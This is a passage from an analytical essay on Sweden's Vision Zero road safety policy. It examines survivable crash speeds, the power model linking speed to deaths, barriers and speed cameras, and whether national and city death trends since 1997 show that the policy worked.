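In 2005, Van der Burg and Van Gorp studied engineers who designed trailers for lorries. The engineers thought they were responsible for obeying traffic law and for making a strong, economical product. They did not seem to think it was their job to find technical solutions that would make traffic safer than the law required. The study covered only one small branch of engineering, but it suggests that designers may treat the legal minimum as their whole duty.

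Public planners have a clearer duty than trailer engineers, because they are supposed to carry out government policy. Värnild and colleagues examined ten of Sweden's 21 regional transport plans for 2014–2025. They chose these ten because the planners had set aside money for safety on both state and municipal roads, which suggested they were more interested in safety than planners elsewhere. Even so, Vision Zero appeared in only five of the plans.

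The researchers found 637 passages that justified a measure. In 338 of them, the planners gave only accessibility reasons, such as easier travel or better public transport. In 21 they gave only safety or environmental reasons, and in the remaining 278 they gave both kinds. Only three of the plans reported how many people had died on the county's roads. In one, the planners wrote that they had no comprehensive picture of the county's greatest safety deficiencies.

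The plan for Skåne, in the far south, came close to handing responsibility back to drivers. It named speeding, alcohol and unused seat belts as major causes of accidents and asked for education, alcohol prevention and new regulations. According to the plan, infrastructure planning could do little about such accidents. Yet the plan's purpose was to decide where to build infrastructure such as median barriers, which can protect people from a speeding or drunk driver on the other side of the road. The government approved all ten plans without changes.

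Värnild and colleagues measured how planners justified projects, not how many lives the projects saved. A road with a median barrier prevents deaths even if the region builds it mainly to speed up lorries. But hardly any of the planners had put safety first, so the danger is a project that improves accessibility but not safety.

Voluntary responsibility has worked better for cars than for transport services. According to Tingvall, car safety improved when buyers could compare crash-test ratings and carmakers began to compete on them. He and his colleagues hoped that customers would also demand safe taxis, buses and goods transport, but almost nothing happened, and taxis still break speed limits. This is probably because a car buyer can look up a rating before paying, while a company that orders a delivery rarely finds out how fast the lorry went.

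### Whether drivers will take less care

Ekelund, a Swedish critic who defended individual responsibility, argued in 1999 that Vision Zero puts so much emphasis on designers that road users may become more reckless. If the state makes bicycle helmets compulsory, he wrote, it signals to people that someone else has already investigated the risks. They may then assume that everything the law allows is safe.

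Taken broadly, this is hard to believe, because it would mean that seat belt laws make people more willing to climb dangerous ladders, and Ekelund offered no evidence of such an effect. More plausibly, drivers who feel protected by a car or a road take less care while driving.

Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist accepted that some safety devices could make drivers less attentive, but they distinguished collision avoidance systems from alcohol interlocks. A collision avoidance system takes over part of the driver's task for the whole journey, so the driver may stop paying attention. In aviation, operators who were used to safety devices became complacent in this way. An alcohol interlock only checks that the driver is sober before the engine starts. It does not help with the driving, so it gives a sober driver no reason to look away from the road.

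The distinction is useful, but it comes from reasoning about devices rather than from measurements of drivers. A tired driver who passes the breath test might still take the result as a sign that they are fit to drive. The distinction also does not cover barriers and roundabouts, which neither take over the driving nor check the driver.

For these, the number of deaths is a better guide. Deaths fell by about 80% on Swedish roads with median barriers, and that figure already accounts for any deaths there caused by drivers taking less care because they felt safer. If the barriers also made drivers less careful on roads without them, the figure would not include that harm, but drivers would have to become very careless there to cancel out such a large gain.

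The objection no longer applies to a car that needs no driver. Its passengers cannot drive carelessly, so people would probably blame the companies that made the car and the bodies that run the road. Volvo said in 2015 that it would take responsibility if its self-driving cars crashed. Cars that drive themselves but need a human on standby are more troublesome, because the human has to step in at once when the system fails, after a long stretch with nothing to do. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist would expect attention to lapse in these conditions.

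## How roads and cars are designed so that mistakes do not kill

Drivers whose attention lapses will sometimes crash, so Vision Zero's designers try to make the crash survivable. In their 1999 paper, Tingvall and Haworth wrote that "no foreseeable accident should be more severe than the tolerance of the human", meaning that no such accident should cause long-term loss of health. They treated mechanical force as a dose that does no serious harm below a threshold. Road authorities can limit the force by slowing or separating traffic, and carmakers can help people withstand harder crashes with seat belts, airbags and fronts that crumple.

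### Speed, energy and force

A moving car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 1,500-kilogram car has about 52 kilojoules at 30 km/h and 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h, which is 2.8 times the energy at 1.7 times the speed. A person would have to fall 3.5 metres to hit the ground at 30 km/h and nearly 10 metres to hit it at 50 km/h.

How badly a crash injures someone depends on how abruptly the body stops. If a car occupant travelling at 50 km/h stops over half a metre, the average force is about 20 times the person's weight, compared with about 200 times over five centimetres. Crumpling metal, a belt that gives slightly and an airbag all lengthen the stopping distance, but a pedestrian has none of them.

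The best predictor of injury severity in a crash is the change in speed that a person or vehicle undergoes, which researchers call "delta-v", according to *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a research review by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity. If a car at 64 km/h hits the side of an identical stationary car, both change speed by about 32 km/h. If it hits the side of a stationary lorry, the lorry hardly moves and the car loses almost all its speed. A pedestrian struck by a car takes on roughly the car's full speed, while the car barely slows.

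### Which speeds people can survive

In 1999, Tingvall and Haworth used this reasoning to set long-term maximum speeds according to the worst collision that a road allows. They assumed best practice in car design and that everyone wore a seat belt. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle*, by Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, lists further assumptions behind these speeds, namely that drivers kept to the limit, that cars had four stars from the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP, then its highest rating, and that nobody braked before the impact. The speeds did not explicitly allow for older people's frailty, and there were no data at the time to check them against.

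The table compares them with two later proposals, in km/h. The British speeds are converted from miles per hour.

| Possible collision | Tingvall and Haworth, 1999 | Road Safety Foundation, 2025 | Rizzi and colleagues, for cars built from 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 | 32, or 16 near schools and hospitals | 40 with a clear view, otherwise 5–7 |
| Side impact | 50 | 48, or 32 with lorries | 60, or 40 with lorries |
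| Head-on | 70 | 48, or 32 with lorries | 80, or 50 with lorries |
| Neither side impact nor head-on | 100+ | Current speeds, with roadside protection | 100+, with barriers in the middle and at the roadside |

The Dutch "sustainable safety" programme adopted the 1999 speeds in its updated version, according to the European Commission. Many engineers also know the three lowest of these speeds from graphs that Per Wramborg published in Sweden in 2005. The Road Safety Foundation points out that those graphs cover only deaths, leave out lorries and motorcycles, and come from data that nobody can now identify.

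Researchers have since estimated the risks from large collections of real crashes. They usually call a speed safe if a crash at that speed has no more than a 10% chance of killing or seriously injuring someone. They chose 10% rather than a figure closer to zero because databases contain too few serious injuries at low speeds to estimate smaller risks reliably. The foundation accepts that some people would still die at its recommended speeds.

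Estimates for head-on crashes differ widely. In 2016, Jurewicz and colleagues put the 10% point at a delta-v of 30 km/h, using American crashes serious enough that a car had to be towed. In 2022, Lubbe and colleagues put it at 56 km/h for each car, using German injury crashes. Two years later, they studied only belted occupants of cars with airbags and good crash ratings, included estimated crashes without injuries, and got 70 to 75 km/h. The old figure of 70 km/h may therefore be about right for people in the best modern cars, but it is too high for many of the cars and people on the road.

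The 30 km/h figure for pedestrians is better supported for deaths than for injuries. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, put the risk of death at 5% at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h, 50% at 59 km/h and 90% at 80 km/h. Its formula gives a risk of about 30% at 50 km/h, six times the risk at 30 km/h. It also found signs of publication bias, so these figures are less exact than they look. The risk of serious injury reaches 10% at about 20 km/h according to Jurewicz and colleagues, or 29 km/h according to Lubbe and colleagues.

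The risk of serious injury also depends on age. In a crash with a car, a 37-year-old motorcyclist has a 10% risk at a closing speed of 48 km/h, while a 65-year-old has the same risk at about 30 km/h.

Rizzi and colleagues reached higher speeds for car crashes because they assumed better technology. They judged that people in a 2030 car could survive a head-on crash at 60 km/h without serious injury, and that automatic braking would first slow the car by 20 km/h, which allows a travel speed of 80 km/h. They accepted no impact speed for pedestrians, because a person knocked over by a car can be badly hurt by hitting the road.

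These speeds are the judgement of seven experts, including Tingvall, some of whom worked for makers of car safety equipment. The experts assumed that a car would be physically unable to go too fast to stop within the range of its sensors. Even if carmakers build such cars from 2030, the group did not expect the Swedish fleet to reach that standard until about 2050. Until then, a road authority that allows 80 km/h without a median barrier is relying on brakes and sensors that many cars do not have.

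### The power model

Injury curves describe what happens once people have crashed, but speed also affects how often they crash. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson covered both effects in his power model of 1981. As *Nilsson's Power Model connecting speed and road trauma* (2010) sets out, fatal crashes vary with the fourth power of the traffic's mean speed, crashes with a death or serious injury with the third power, and all injury crashes with the second. For fatal crashes, the formula is:

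fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (new mean speed ÷ old mean speed)⁴

If the mean speed falls from 90 to 80 km/h, the number of fatal crashes is multiplied by (80 ÷ 90)⁴ = 0.62, a drop of about 38%. Crashes with a death or serious injury fall by 30% and all injury crashes by 21%. Slowing traffic by just 1 km/h, from 80 to 79 km/h, should prevent about 5% of fatal crashes.

The model uses the speed people actually drive, which usually changes much less than the speed limit. When Norway lowered the limit from 90 to 80 km/h on 393 kilometres of road, the mean speed fell only from 85.1 to 82.2 km/h. The model's fourth-power formula predicts 13% fewer fatal crashes from that change. Deaths fell by 22%, but that figure is very uncertain because there were so few. Injury crashes, which were more common, fell by 12%.

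Nilsson (2004) tested the model in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* and found that it worked for fatal crashes but underestimated the effect of speed on the number of deaths. A fast crash is more likely to kill several people.

Rune Elvik has revised the model twice. *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* (Elvik, 2013) used 526 estimates from 115 studies. The best exponent for fatal crashes was 4.1 on rural roads and motorways but only 2.6 in towns, where the uncertainty was large. Elvik also pointed out a flaw in the formula, which gives the same percentage fall in fatal crashes when speed drops from 20 to 15 km/h as when it drops from 100 to 75 km/h, although hardly anyone dies in a crash at 20 km/h.

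He therefore tried an exponential model, in which the effect depends on how many km/h the traffic slows by. Each 1 km/h reduction prevents about 7% of the remaining fatal crashes. Both models fitted the data extremely well. He preferred the exponential model overall, though the power model did slightly better for fatal crashes in one of his two analyses.

The second revision, by Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, used only studies with data from after 2000. The exponent rose to 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. For a fall in mean speed from 90 to 80 km/h, the different versions give these results:

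| Version | Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson's fourth power | Fatal crashes | 38% |
| Exponential model, 2013 | Fatal crashes | 50% |
| Power of 5.5, 2019 | Deaths | 48% |
| Exponential model, 2019 | Deaths | 55% |

Elvik and colleagues suggest that speed may matter more now that cars are safer because a driver with modern brakes and stability control can narrowly avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas a driver in an older car would have crashed at both speeds. But they had only 18 estimates for deaths, and a simple weighted average of these gave an exponent of 4.4. The evidence that the effect of speed has grown is fairly weak, though there is very strong evidence that slower traffic saves lives.

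### Median barriers and roundabouts

On an ordinary two-lane road, two cars travelling at 90 km/h can collide head-on at a closing speed of 180 km/h. Swedish engineers found a cheap way to prevent this without building a motorway. Their "2+1" road has two lanes in one direction and one in the other, with a barrier separating the two directions. The middle lane changes direction every few kilometres so that drivers in both directions can overtake. A driver who drifts across hits the barrier at a shallow angle and slows down along it.

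Many people were sceptical when the road administration opened the first 2+1 road in 1998, but the design has cut deaths by around 80%. The first route had a record of many fatal crashes, and deaths on such a road tend to fall somewhat by chance even if nobody rebuilds it, so results from a single road need caution. But chance could hardly explain a reduction of this size on 2+1 roads generally, and the barrier prevents the kind of crash that used to kill people there.

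Rizzi and colleagues cite an estimate that flexible roadside barriers prevent about 90% of serious injuries when cars run off fast rural roads. Paved shoulders with rumble lines, which wake or warn a drifting driver, prevent 20% to 30% of these crashes. Rumble lines are much cheaper than barriers, so an authority with little money may still prefer to put them on many roads.

At a crossroads, a driver who misses a red light can hit another car squarely in the door, where there is little metal to crumple before the impact reaches the occupant. A roundabout makes drivers slow down, and any collisions are more likely to be glancing than right-angled. Tingvall and Haworth wrote that a safe junction might have more crashes than a less safe one.

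An invented example shows how a junction can become safer even when it has more crashes. Suppose a crossroads has ten crashes a year and one in a hundred kills somebody, so there is a death about every ten years. A roundabout replaces it and has fifteen crashes a year, but only one in two thousand kills somebody. Deaths would fall by 92.5%, to about one every 133 years, in line with the roundabout study that had impressed Tingvall. But local drivers would see more dented cars and might well conclude that the junction had become more dangerous.

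### Slower streets and speed cameras

In towns, road authorities can seldom separate cars from pedestrians with barriers, because people need to cross the street. Sweden therefore let municipalities lower speed limits to 30 km/h. A slower driver has more time to stop, and a pedestrian who is hit anyway is much more likely to survive.

A new speed limit sign alone does not slow drivers to 30 km/h. When South Australia lowered its general urban limit from 60 to 50 km/h, the mean speed on one group of roads fell from 55.8 to 52.0 km/h, injury crashes on those roads fell by 23%, and deaths fell by 37%. On 181 kilometres of Canadian streets where the limit went from 50 to 40 km/h, the mean speed dropped by only about 3 km/h, yet injury crashes halved. Under the power model, the expected reduction in injury crashes would be about 23%, so chance or some factor other than speed probably contributed.

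The studies that Elvik and colleagues reviewed in 2019 do not cover speed limits as low as 30 km/h. Zones with that limit often also have humps or narrowed streets, and the review left out studies of such physical changes because nobody could separate their effect from that of speed. The distinction matters to a town council mainly if it puts up signs without humps and expects the same results.

Speed cameras are easier to evaluate because they do not change the street. Authorities often install them where there have recently been many crashes, so crashes would probably fall by chance even without cameras. All the camera studies in the 2019 review corrected for this and for long-term trends. At 1,952 camera sites in Britain, mean speed fell from 54.5 to 50.7 km/h and injury crashes fell by 16%. On Norwegian roads with cameras that measure average speed over a stretch, mean speed fell from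 82.0 to 75.7 km/h and injury crashes fell by 21%.

In one Australian study of cameras across a state, injury crashes fell by only about 5%, although mean speed fell by nearly 4 km/h. The power model with the 2019 exponent gives an expected fall of 19%. The model describes an average over many roads, so a government that uses it to forecast the result of one programme may be far off.

### Belt reminders, interlocks and automatic braking

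All the speeds that Tingvall and Haworth considered safe for car occupants depend on the occupants wearing seat belts. Krafft and colleagues (2006) studied 3,000 Swedish drivers and found that 82.3% wore their belt in cars without a seat belt reminder, 93.0% in cars with a mild reminder and 98.9% in cars with a full one. People who buy newer cars may be more careful to begin with, which would explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. The study measured belt use, not deaths.

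Alcohol interlocks prevent crashes rather than making them less severe. The World Health Organization estimated in 2018 that alcohol plays a part in 5% to 35% of road deaths, depending on the country, so interlocks in all cars could prevent many deaths. By 2017, 97% of Swedish public transport buses had one, which shows only that companies can use the device on a large scale. Buses are poor evidence of how many lives interlocks would save in private cars, because bus drivers are professionals and few of them drove drunk before interlocks were installed.

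Automatic emergency braking is now common. The first systems made a car 38% less likely to hit another from behind, according to studies that Rizzi and colleagues cite. Braking helps less in a head-on crash, where the system may have only about a second to react.

### Deaths that these measures do not reach

Motorcyclists benefit least from these designs because they have no seat belt or crumple zone. They account for 28% of road deaths worldwide and 15% in Europe. Rizzi and colleagues proposed a maximum of 40 km/h for motorcycles through junctions, but conceded that the risk of death or serious injury might not be very low even at that speed. They did not expect motorcycles to get a speed limiter that riders cannot switch off.

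A lorry is dangerous at any speed if it runs over a pedestrian or cyclist, because its weight causes the injuries. The only remedies are to prevent the collision or to close the gaps under the lorry so that nobody can end up beneath the wheels. Tingvall and Haworth doubted in 1999 that a car could ever protect its occupants in a fast head-on crash with a lorry, even if the lorry had a soft front.

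Crashes in which a single car leaves the road account for about 31% of fatal crashes in the European Union, and most rural roads will not get barriers along both sides soon. Cars are crash-tested for side impacts with a pole at only around 30 km/h. Road authorities could cut down roadside trees, but they have not done so along thousands of kilometres of minor road.

Collisions with moose are another danger in Sweden, because a car's strongest parts pass under the animal's body, which then hits the windscreen and roof. Fences can prevent up to 80% of these collisions, but authorities have mostly built them on busy, fast roads. Where there is no fence and drivers cannot see the roadside clearly, Rizzi and colleagues would limit speed to 60 km/h.

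Some serious injuries involve no car. For example, a cyclist can slip on gravel and be permanently injured, even on a street with a safe speed limit.

### Whether the approach ignores likelihood

Robert Morgan, the Australian engineer who doubted that zero was attainable, has also attacked the design rule. Risk depends on both how likely a crash is and how bad it would be, and he argued in 2018 that the Safe System "looks at only half the equation". In slides for an inquiry by Victoria's parliament, Morgan (2020) gave the example of 40 km/h limits outside every school. One was on Bulleen Road in Melbourne, where, he said, pupils rarely used the footpath and never crossed, because 99% of them reached the school by a side street. Each site cost 50,000 to 60,000 Australian dollars. He thought the limit there slowed traffic for no good purpose and used money that problem sites needed.

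The general criticism is wrong about many of the measures, because interlocks, rumble lines and lower speeds all make crashes less likely. The power model includes this effect of speed. Tingvall and Haworth also proposed that authorities rate each road against the speed table and use traffic volume to decide which faults matter most. Under their scheme, a dangerous junction with 20,000 cars a day would take priority over an identical one with 200.

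But Morgan is right about the table, which sets a limit of 30 km/h whether one pedestrian crosses in a week or a thousand cross in a day. If a state spends 55,000 dollars at each of 100 schools, the total is 5.5 million. If only ten have a real problem, it could fix those for 550,000 and spend nearly 5 million on proper crossings or on other dangerous roads. To prevent as many deaths as possible with its money, a government has to estimate where they are likely to happen.

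Defenders can rightly answer that crash records are a poor guide to risk at any one school. Deaths are so rare that a site with none in twenty years may have been lucky, and waiting for a child to die before acting would defeat the purpose of the policy. But an authority can count cars and children crossing before anyone is hurt. By Morgan's account of Bulleen Road, a count there would have shown almost no children to protect.

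Morgan also told the inquiry that Victoria would reduce deaths and serious injuries more if it looked at all crashes instead of only the severe ones. Studying all crashes gives engineers more data, which helps at sites where minor and fatal crashes have the same cause. But an engineer who counted every crash equally might keep a crossroads where a roundabout would have more minor crashes but fewer deaths.

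The word "foreseeable" already makes likelihood part of the design rule. A head-on crash is foreseeable on any undivided road, and a child running out is foreseeable near a school. But Tingvall and Haworth did not say how unlikely a crash has to be before a designer may disregard it. Somebody has to decide that for each road, and Morgan's example suggests that Victoria did so without looking closely at who used the street.

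## What happened to road deaths in countries that adopted it

In 1997, the year of the vote, 541 people died on Swedish roads. In 2025 the number was 203, the lowest since the end of the Second World War, according to Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official yearly statistics. Vision Zero can be credited with this fall only if safety measures caused it and the goal of zero led to those measures. The evidence that deaths fell is strong, but the evidence that safety measures caused the fall is mixed, and there is little evidence that the goal led to the measures.

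### Sweden's deaths and its interim targets

Road deaths fell unevenly, from 471 in 2007 to 221 in 2019 and 204 in 2020. They rose to 229 in 2023, then fell to a record low in 2025, one death below the previous record. The 2025 rate was 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people, 71% lower than in 2000.

Children have benefited most. They made up around 12% of road deaths in the late 1980s and about 5% in the past decade. Nine children died in 2025, none of them in a car, lorry or bus.

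Sweden has had three interim targets for deaths since the vote:

| Target year | Baseline | Maximum number of deaths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | About 540 (1996) | 270 | 471, missed |
| 2020 | About 440 (average for 2006–2008) | 220 | 204, met |
| 2030 | 266 (average for 2017–2019) | 133 | 203 in 2025, behind schedule |

The pandemic helped Sweden meet its 2020 target, the only one it met, by reducing driving. Traffic grew by 4.2% in 2021 and 2.8% in 2022, and deaths rose again to 210 and then 227, which was above the 2020 target.

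The counting method had also changed. Since 2010 statisticians have systematically left suicides out of the official number, whereas the baseline of 440 came from earlier years. There were 36 suicides in road traffic in 2022, according to Hurtig and colleagues, and 21 in 2024, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*. If the number in 2020 was in that range, a count that included suicides would have been between 225 and 240, just above the target. Leaving suicides out of a count of accidents is reasonable, but comparing numbers from before and after 2010 without adjusting for the change exaggerates the improvement.

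### Whether Sweden will meet the 2030 target

On a steady path from 266 deaths to 133, Sweden would have had about 177 in 2025. The actual number was 14% higher. In 2022 it was 7.5% above the path, so Sweden has fallen further behind even though deaths have gone down. To reach 133 in 2030, it now has to cut deaths by about 8% a year for five years. Between 2019 and 2025 it cut them by 1.4% a year, and at that pace there would still be about 189 deaths in 2030.

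Trafikanalys' official assessment, *Uppföljning av de transportpolitiska målen 2026* (2026), similarly concludes that deaths and serious injuries are falling, but probably too slowly for Sweden to reach the target.

The agency was less clear a year earlier. In its English summary, *Follow-up of transport policy objectives 2025* (2025), Transport Analysis stated on one page that progress was too slow for 2030 and on another that halving road deaths by then "appears realistic" if current trends continue. The second statement holds only if "current trends" means the change in the latest year. Deaths had just fallen 8%, from 229 to 210 by the figures then available, and six more years at that rate would bring them to about 125.

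Some conditions that analysts track have even worsened. Hurtig and colleagues reported that seat belt use among car occupants fell from 97.9% in 2020 to 95.7% in 2021. The police also carried out far fewer breath tests during the pandemic, and just under a million in 2022.

The EU's target for Sweden is stricter than Sweden's own. It is half the number of deaths in 2019 alone, or at most 110. The Swedish baseline also includes 2018, an unusually bad year with 324 deaths, which makes the national target 23 deaths higher.

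### Norway, the European Union and Australia

Norway had 303 road deaths in 1997 and 87 in 2024, when its rate per head was lower than Sweden's. Deaths rose in 2025, when the road authority's preliminary count was 111 (Lokmat Times, *Traffic deaths in Norway spike in 2025*, 2026). After studying each fatal crash, the authority revised the count to 106 deaths in 96 crashes (Statens vegvesen, *En av de verste ulykkessomrene på ti år*, 2026).

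Chance could explain much of this. If the underlying risk had not changed, two such years would still differ by 19 or more deaths about one time in six. Norway had 116 deaths in 2022 and 110 in 2023, so the low count in 2024 may have been luck.

Road deaths in Norway have been high in 2026 too. By 18 September, 91 people had died, 57 of them between May and August. *Ulykker på veiene* (Sundby, 2026) gave the road authority's preliminary count at the start of October as 95, the highest in ten years. Statistics Norway, which keeps its own count, recorded 98 deaths from January to October, according to *Flere dør i trafikken* (Rizvi, 2026). Norway's national transport plan allows at most 50 deaths in 2030.

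Statens vegvesen says head-on crashes are the biggest problem this year, with 38 by mid-September. Most of these roads therefore presumably have no median barrier. The authority also found that inadequate driving ability contributed to 36% of the fatal crashes in 2025, high speed to 33%, and alcohol or drugs to 25%.

In the European Union, 19,350 people died on the roads in 2025, according to the final count in the European Commission's *Road safety statistics for 2025 confirm drop in EU road deaths* (2026). That is 3% fewer than the 19,940 in 2024. The EU wants to halve deaths between 2019 and 2030, but by 2025 they had fallen by only 15%.

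ETSC's *New EU figures show 3% dip in road deaths* (2026) gives the required cut in deaths as 4.6% a year, which is correct only if each year's cut is measured against the 2019 total. Measured against the previous year's deaths, as yearly changes usually are, the required cut was 6.1% a year from the start. Because the EU has fallen behind, it now needs to cut deaths by about 10% a year, more than three times what it achieved in 2025.

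Most EU member states are behind schedule on halving road deaths. According to preliminary figures in the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*, only Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Poland and Romania are on course. Sweden is not, although it had the lowest death rate in the EU, at 20 per million inhabitants. Romania still has one of the highest. A country with very dangerous roads can halve its deaths with measures that Sweden took decades ago, so progress towards the target is a poor measure of the quality of a country's safety policy.

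Australia is the clearest disappointment. It has adopted the Safe System principles and aims to halve deaths by 2030 and reach zero by 2050, but deaths have been rising for about five years. In the twelve months to April 2024, 1,296 people died, only 5% fewer than the 1,367 in 2010. The population grew by more than a fifth in that time, so the risk per person fell by roughly 23%.

### Whether Sweden's decline quickened after 1997

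Swedish road deaths had been falling for decades before anyone proposed zero. In 1970 there were 1,307. If Vision Zero made a large difference, deaths should have fallen faster after 1997 than before. The average yearly decline is:

yearly decline = 1 − (deaths at the end ÷ deaths at the start)^(1 ÷ number of years)

Road deaths in Sweden fell from 1,307 in 1970 to 541 in 1997, an average decline of 3.2% a year. By 2025 they had fallen to 203, an average decline of 3.4% a year from 1997.

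The long-run pace of decline hardly changed after the vote, and the change in how suicides are counted is enough to remove the tiny difference. Adding 21 to 36 suicides to the number for 2025 brings the later decline down to about 3% a year. Adjusting for population growth has the opposite effect. Deaths per head fell by about 3.5% a year before the vote and 4.1% a year after it, or 3.6% with suicides included.

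Shorter periods look very different from one another:

| Period | Deaths at start and end | Average yearly decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | 772 to 541 | 5.0% |
| 1997–2007 | 541 to 471 | 1.4% |
| 2007–2019 | 471 to 221 | 6.1% |
| 2019–2025 | 221 to 203 | 1.4% |

A single good or bad year at the start or end of a period can change the result a good deal. It is therefore unfair to judge the policy only by the decade after the vote, when progress slowed sharply, or only by 2007 to 2019, a period that would let a supporter call it a triumph.

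Supporters have reason to expect a delay, because roads still have to be rebuilt after parliament votes and most drivers keep their old cars for years. Hurtig and colleagues say that, as a rule of thumb, a new car safety system takes up to 30 years to have its full effect. By that reasoning, some benefits of decisions made in the late 1990s are only now arriving.

Vision Zero may have kept road deaths falling in Sweden, even if they fell no faster after 1997 than before. Sweden had already made large gains from measures such as compulsory seat belts, which a country can introduce only once, so the decline might have slowed without something new. Sweden's own figures cannot settle this, because nobody knows what would have happened without the vote.

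### Countries without the same goal

Other countries give a rough idea of what would have happened without Vision Zero. Denmark had the slogan that every accident is one too many, but it used numerical targets and did not adopt Vision Zero in the 1990s. The British government also set targets until 2010, without a national goal of zero deaths. Norway adopted Vision Zero a few years after Sweden.

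| Country | Deaths in 1997 | Deaths in 2025 | Total fall | Average yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 541 | 203 | 62% | 3.4% |
| Norway | 303 | 106 | 65% | 3.7% |
| Denmark | 489 | 143 | 71% | 4.3% |
| Great Britain | 3,599 | 1,556 | 57% | 3.0% |

Denmark's 143 road deaths in 2025 were its second-lowest number since records began in the 1930s, according to B.T.'s *Færre dræbte og tilskadekomne i trafikken i første del af 2026* (2026). It had 40 deaths in the first five months of 2026, compared with more than 50 in the same months of every year since 2022. The British number comes from Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026).

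If Swedish road deaths had fallen at the British rate since 1997, Sweden would have had about 234 in 2025, 31 more than it did. At the Danish rate, it would have had about 158, or 45 fewer than it did. Vision Zero therefore appears to have helped or harmed depending on the comparison country, so these comparisons are weak evidence for either.

The comparison with Denmark is somewhat unfair to Sweden, because Denmark had more easy improvements left to make. In 1997 Denmark had about 93 road deaths per million people, while Sweden had about 61. Sweden's rate in 2025 was still a little lower than Denmark's. Britain is a better match because it started at about 63 per million, and it now has about 23. Most of the gap between Britain and Sweden opened recently. Between 2015 and 2025, deaths fell by 22% in Sweden and only 10% in Britain.

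That is the best result for Sweden in these figures. But deaths in Denmark fell by 20% over the same ten years, and Britain had no goal of zero and had also let its numerical targets lapse. The British slowdown could therefore be the result of the government no longer setting targets of any kind.

Sweden is also getting harder to compare with other European countries, because the EU has its own goal of close to zero road deaths by 2050, which covers countries such as Denmark. Claes Tingvall, one of Vision Zero's architects, also chaired Euro NCAP, whose safety ratings influence which cars people buy in Denmark as much as in Sweden. If Vision Zero helped make cars safer throughout Europe, it saved lives in countries that never adopted it, and comparing Sweden with those countries would understate its effect.

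### Other reasons why deaths fell

Road deaths fell by similar proportions in Denmark, Britain and Sweden around the financial crisis. Between 2007 and 2010, they fell by 37% in Denmark, from 406 to 255, and by 37% in Britain, from 2,946 to 1,850. In Sweden they fell by 44%, from 471 to 266, but Sweden stopped counting suicides as road deaths in 2010. With the 21 to 36 suicides added back, the Swedish fall was between 36% and 39%.

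Three countries with different road safety policies saw almost the same drop in road deaths in the same three years. The most likely cause is the recession. When the economy shrinks, fewer lorries are on the road, and young people, who crash more than others, have less money to drive. More than half of Sweden's reduction in road deaths since 1997 came in those years, so much of the decline that people credit to Vision Zero may have had little to do with the policy.

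Safer cars are another shared cause. Manufacturers sell the same models across Europe, under the same EU standards. Drivers in both Sweden and Denmark who replaced a 1995 car with a 2015 one were much better protected in a crash.

Better emergency care also turns some deaths into injuries. Official statistics count a road death only if the person dies within 30 days of the crash, so a hospital that keeps a badly injured patient alive lowers the number even if the roads are no safer. One check is whether serious injuries fall along with deaths. In Britain in 2025, deaths fell by 3%, but the number of people killed or seriously injured rose by 4%. This is only a warning sign, because changes in how the police record injuries can produce the same pattern.

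Hurtig and colleagues add changes in the weather, the age of the population and the amount of traffic. More traffic makes the safety work look less effective than it is, because each kilometre driven can become safer while the number of deaths stays the same.

### How much the safety measures contributed

Barriers, lower speeds and seat belt reminders work when researchers study them one at a time, so they must have prevented some deaths, but how many is uncertain.

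In Sweden, 203 people died on the roads in 2025. Of these, 73% died outside built-up areas, most often on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h. Few died on the roads with the highest limits, where most traffic now has a barrier beside it. This pattern fits what the engineers intended. Of the 203, 95 were motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and others outside cars, lorries and buses, the people whom barriers and airbags protect least.

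Hurtig and colleagues reported that the average travel speed fell from just over 78 km/h in 2018 to just over 75 km/h in 2022. Under Nilsson's power model, that drop should reduce fatal crashes by about 15%. Deaths in 2022 were also about 15% below the 2017–2019 average. The match is partly luck, since cars and roads also changed in those years and the yearly number of deaths varies by chance. But it suggests that slower driving alone could account for a good part of the recent fall in deaths.

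Even then, Vision Zero may not be why people slowed down. Speed cameras and lower limits are part of the policy, but expensive fuel, which is not, also gives drivers a reason to slow down.

### Whether the goal caused the measures

If barriers and slower traffic saved a hundred lives a year in Sweden, Vision Zero would account only for the lives saved by measures that Sweden would not have taken without it.

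The timing offers some support. The first 2+1 road opened in 1998, so engineers must have begun planning it before the vote, but perhaps after Tingvall announced the goal of zero in 1995. Officials have also been able to cite the interim targets whenever they argue for more barriers.

In the regional plans that Värnild and colleagues studied, planners rarely gave safety as their main reason for building things. Governments also dropped or delayed measures that the goal of zero deaths seemed to require, such as alcohol interlocks in all new cars.

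An economist could argue that Sweden did not need a goal of zero to justify most of what it did. Elvik estimated that cost-effective measures alone could have prevented 50% to 60% of road deaths within ten years, whereas Sweden took 28 years to cut deaths by 62%. But the government was not following its cost-benefit analyses, and a goal that embarrasses ministers may be needed to get even the worthwhile measures built.

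The hardest problem in isolating the goal's effect is that countries choose whether to adopt it. Sweden already had some of the safest roads in the world in 1997. Its voters and officials cared enough about road safety to pass such a policy, and they would probably have kept building safer roads without the goal.

Denmark's record suggests that a country can cut deaths quickly without Vision Zero, while Australia's suggests that adopting the goal is not enough. The goal could still help a government that also has the money and the will to act on it. To find out, researchers would have to count specific decisions that the goal changed, such as a road authority building a barrier it had earlier rejected on cost, because national death totals cannot show whether the goal made the difference.

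## What happened in cities that adopted it

City records are a better test of Vision Zero than national ones because a mayor controls streets more directly than a national government does, and researchers can compare a city with its suburbs or with other cities. However, many cities have so few deaths that chance can obscure the policy's effect. New York and San Francisco promised zero deaths by a fixed year, which Sweden had refused to do.

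### New York before and after 2014

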